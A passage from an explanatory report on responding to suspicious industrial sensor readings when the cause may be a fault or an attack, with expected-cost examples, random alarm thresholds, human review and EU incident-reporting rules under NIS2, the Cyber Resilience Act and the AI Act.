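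| Keep using the sensor, with less weight | Keeps some useful data | Leaves the attacker some influence |
| Disconnect the sensor | Loses data | Stops false readings from this source |
| Save the logs and original readings | Helps engineers find the cause | Keeps evidence that the intruder might delete |
| Change passwords and keys | Wastes some work | Locks out an intruder who stole them |
| Check other sources | May find more sensors from a bad batch | May find more sources under the intruder's control |

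Recalibrating a sensor to correct for an attack can make its readings wrong once the attack stops. Suppose an intruder on the network adds 5 °C to a thermometer's readings. A technician compares the display with a reference thermometer and changes the settings to subtract 5 °C. When the intruder stops, the technician's correction will make the readings 5 °C too low.

Saving records and checking other sources help with both faults and attacks, so an operator can do them before knowing the cause. Doing them before any repair matters because replacing a sensor or reinstalling its software may erase the evidence that would have identified the cause.

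### A decision with uncertain causes

Suppose a water plant gets a strange pressure reading. Continuing as normal costs 5 if the cause is a fault, because the plant wastes a little water, but 5,000 if it is an attack that goes on to wreck the pumps. Shutting down costs 100 either way. If p is the chance of an attack, the average cost of continuing is

5 × (1 − p) + 5,000 × p

At a 5% chance of attack, the expected loss without a shutdown is 4.75 + 250, or about 255, compared with 100 for shutting down. The plant should therefore shut down, even though a fault is 19 times as likely as an attack. The two options have equal expected losses when 5 + 4,995p = 100, where p is the chance of attack, which gives a break-even chance of about 1.9%.

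Now suppose the plant also has a reduced mode, in which it runs at low pressure using backup sensors. This costs 20 either way.

| Chance of attack | Continue as normal | Reduced mode | Shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| 1% | 55 | 20 | 100 |
| 5% | 255 | 20 | 100 |
| 20% | 1,004 | 20 | 100 |

The reduced mode has the lowest expected loss whenever the chance of an attack is above about 0.3%. An operator who can't say whether the chance is 1% or 20% would still make the same choice, which is useful because the base rate of attacks is so uncertain. Below about 0.3%, continuing has the lowest expected loss. At 0.1%, shutting down for every anomaly would lead to about ten times the expected loss of continuing.

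The reduced mode also makes knowing the cause less valuable. Suppose the chance of attack is 5% and the operator can only continue or shut down. Without knowing the cause, the operator's average cost is 100. An operator who always knew the cause would continue after a fault and shut down after an attack, for an average cost of 9.75, so knowing the cause saves about 90. With the reduced mode available, the average cost is 20 without knowing the cause and 5.75 with that knowledge, a saving of only about 14.

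An imperfect test helps even less. Suppose a test mislabels 5% of faults and 5% of attacks, and the operator shuts down when it indicates an attack and continues otherwise. The average loss is 26.5, nearly half of it from the few attacks that the test misses. That is higher than the average loss of 20 from using the reduced mode every time without a test.

These results depend on the reduced mode being safe. If an attack would still cost 1,000 in that mode, its average cost at a 5% chance of attack would be 69, and shutting down would be better once the chance rose above about 8%. Some equipment has no reduced mode, but where a safe one exists, taking the same first step for both causes is a better default than either of the other two approaches. Clear evidence of an intruder is still a good reason to go straight to the measures against attacks.

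The response should also depend on how much time is available. Ahmed and colleagues point out that a large tank may take a long time to overflow, while a surge in a power grid can do damage instantly. The tank's operator may have time to investigate before choosing a response, but the grid needs an automatic one chosen in advance.

### Attackers who exploit the response

The cost example uses a fixed chance of attack, but an attacker can adapt to the operator's rule. If a plant always shuts down after a suspicious reading, an attacker can stop production by sending just one. The attackers in the simulated motor factory imitated faults to stop production. In the cost example, ten such readings would cost the plant 1,000 if it shut down each time and 200 if it used the reduced mode.

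Repeated alarms should therefore change the response. If the same sensor has caused three unexplained shutdowns, it makes more sense to disconnect it and find out why than to shut down a fourth time. Treating every anomaly as routine maintenance can also help an attacker. Ahmed and colleagues warn that intelligent attackers might hide their attacks within a plant's ordinary fault checks, though they give no example.

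A visible reaction also helps an attacker work out the alarm threshold. Suppose the attacker knows that it is between 0 and 8 °C. If an error of 4 °C causes a reaction, the threshold is below 4, so the attacker tries 2 °C next, halving the range with each attempt. Six attempts narrow the range to about 0.1 °C. Sensor noise would make the estimate less precise, and the attempts that set off an alarm might expose the attacker.

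### Unpredictable checks

A threshold that changes at random is harder to exploit. The outdoor thermometer described earlier sets off an alarm at a residual of 1.5 °C, so an attacker who replaces the readings completely can keep the residual at 1.4 °C indefinitely. If the software instead picks a random threshold between 1.0 and 2.0 °C for every reading, each of these false readings has a 40% chance of setting off the alarm. To be sure of avoiding it, the attacker has to keep the residual below 1.0 °C.

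A fixed threshold of 1.0 °C would have the same safe limit, but it would cause six or seven false alarms a day, compared with about 1.2 for the random threshold. However, the random threshold may miss a brief attack. A single reading with a residual of 1.8 °C would always set off the alarm with a fixed threshold of 1.5 °C, but has a 20% chance of getting past the random threshold.

Random inspections have a similar weakness. If an inspector visits a sensor on a random 10% of days, someone who tampers with it every day for a month has about a 96% chance of tampering on an inspection day, but someone who needs only one false reading to win a bet has a 10% chance.

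Little direct evidence shows how well such measures work against real attackers. The best comes from a test on a real motor, in which random watermarks exposed the one replay attack that researchers tried. The NIS2 Directive (European Union, 2022), a law on the cybersecurity of important services, lets supervisors make random checks on essential operators. But these checks are meant to enforce the security rules, so the directive is weak evidence on whether surprise inspections would catch someone falsifying a sensor.

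### Delayed disclosure and human review

An operator can also keep its reaction secret for a while, so that the attacker can't easily tell whether the false data worked. For example, the control system might switch to a backup sensor while the display still shows the suspect reading. But anyone else who relies on that reading remains in danger, so the operator should warn them privately.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, allows limited delays in sharing reports of security problems. Manufacturers report these problems to a national response team, which normally passes the reports to its counterparts in other countries. The team may postpone this in exceptional circumstances for good security reasons, but only for as long as strictly necessary. The manufacturer must still inform affected users. The law treats early disclosure as a possible risk, but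 it provides no evidence of how often a delay prevents an attack.

Human reviewers can use evidence that the software lacks. A phone call would have cleared up the suspicious login at the Illinois water utility. But people also make mistakes, as when engineers at the Saudi plant mistook the first shutdown for a malfunction.

A site can produce more alarms than people can review. If 1,000 thermometers each gave a false alarm every two and a half days, the site would have 400 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, checking them would take about 67 hours of work a day. It is more practical to let software choose minor, reversible steps, such as using a backup sensor, and to require human approval for a long shutdown or an accusation. An attacker might still flood the reviewers with false alarms to hide a real attack, so the software needs a safe default for alarms that nobody has checked.

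### What the law asks companies to report

Companies in the EU may have to report an incident before they know its cause. The NIS2 directive, applied through each country's national law, covers operators in sectors such as energy, transport and health. It defines an incident as an event that compromises data or services, whether or not anyone intended it. Operators must report an incident if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others.

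The European Union sets three main deadlines for reporting a significant incident. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, the operator must send an early warning that states, where applicable, whether it suspects a malicious or unlawful act. The operator must send an update with a first assessment within 72 hours of becoming aware. The final report, due a month after the update, must describe the likely root cause. If the operator suspects a crime, the authorities must also advise it on how to report the incident to the police.

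This resembles the view that the first step should be the same for a fault and an attack and the follow-up should differ. A company must first report a suspicion and has about a month to investigate. That may be too short, because finding the real cause at the Saudi plant took about two months. Under these deadlines, a final report on the first shutdown would probably have listed the cause as a malfunction.

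For some digital services, a suspicion of malice also affects whether the company has to report an incident. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets reporting thresholds for services such as cloud computing. If a suspected malicious act has compromised a cloud service's data, the provider must report it however few users it affects. Otherwise, it must report compromised data only if this affects more than 5% of its EU users or more than 1 million of them, whichever is smaller.

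Suppose a cloud service has 2 million users in the EU. A bug that corrupts the data of 50,000 users falls below the threshold of 100,000, though the provider might still have to report it for another reason, such as a large financial loss. If the provider suspects that an intruder corrupted the data of 50 users, it must report the incident. A good argument for this difference is that a small intrusion may be the start of a larger one. But the difference also gives a company that wants to avoid reporting a reason to call an ambiguous problem a bug.

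Under the same regulation, the deadlines start when a company becomes aware of a significant incident, meaning that an initial assessment has made it reasonably certain that one has occurred. The deadlines start even if the cause is uncertain, so the company can't wait for a full diagnosis before sending the first warning.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers, such as companies that sell internet-connected sensors. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms that the Act's reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026, more than a year before most of its product requirements. Manufacturers must report severe security incidents and any vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. For a severe incident, the European Union (2024) requires manufacturers to send a warning within 24 hours and to say in it at least whether they suspect a malicious or unlawful act.

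A full notification is due within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. The final report is due within a month for a severe incident, and within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited vulnerability. *CRA reporting obligations*, a guide by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, suggests that manufacturers consider a voluntary report if they are unsure how to classify an event.

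The AI Act places more emphasis on harm. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious injuries and serious damage to property or the environment, but it doesn't require them to say whether they suspect malice. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, with shorter deadlines of 10 days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

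| | NIS2 Directive | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Operators of important services | Manufacturers of digital products | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| What they report | Incidents with a significant impact | Severe security incidents and exploited vulnerabilities | Serious incidents, defined mainly by harm |
| First deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours | 2, 10 or 15 days |
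| Must the report mention suspected malice? | Yes, where applicable | Yes, for severe incidents | No |

After reporting, the AI provider must investigate. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists software updates, hardware replacements and changes to log files or sensor data among the alterations to consider. A provider that replaced a suspect sensor before telling the authorities might therefore break the rule, even if the sensor was only worn out.

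This duty probably has little practical effect so far. Most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. These dates reflect an amendment the EU published in July 2026.

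The EU's separate reporting rules for medical devices define an incident as any malfunction or deterioration in a device's characteristics or performance, including user errors caused by poor design. The definition doesn't mention intent, so a falsely high reading from a glucose monitor appears to count whether the sensor has aged or someone has altered the software. For AI systems that are medical devices or their safety components, Article 73 requires reports only on breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, leaving physical harm to the medical-device rules. If an intruder in a hospital's network caused the false reading, the hospital might also have to report it under NIS2 and say that it suspects an attack.
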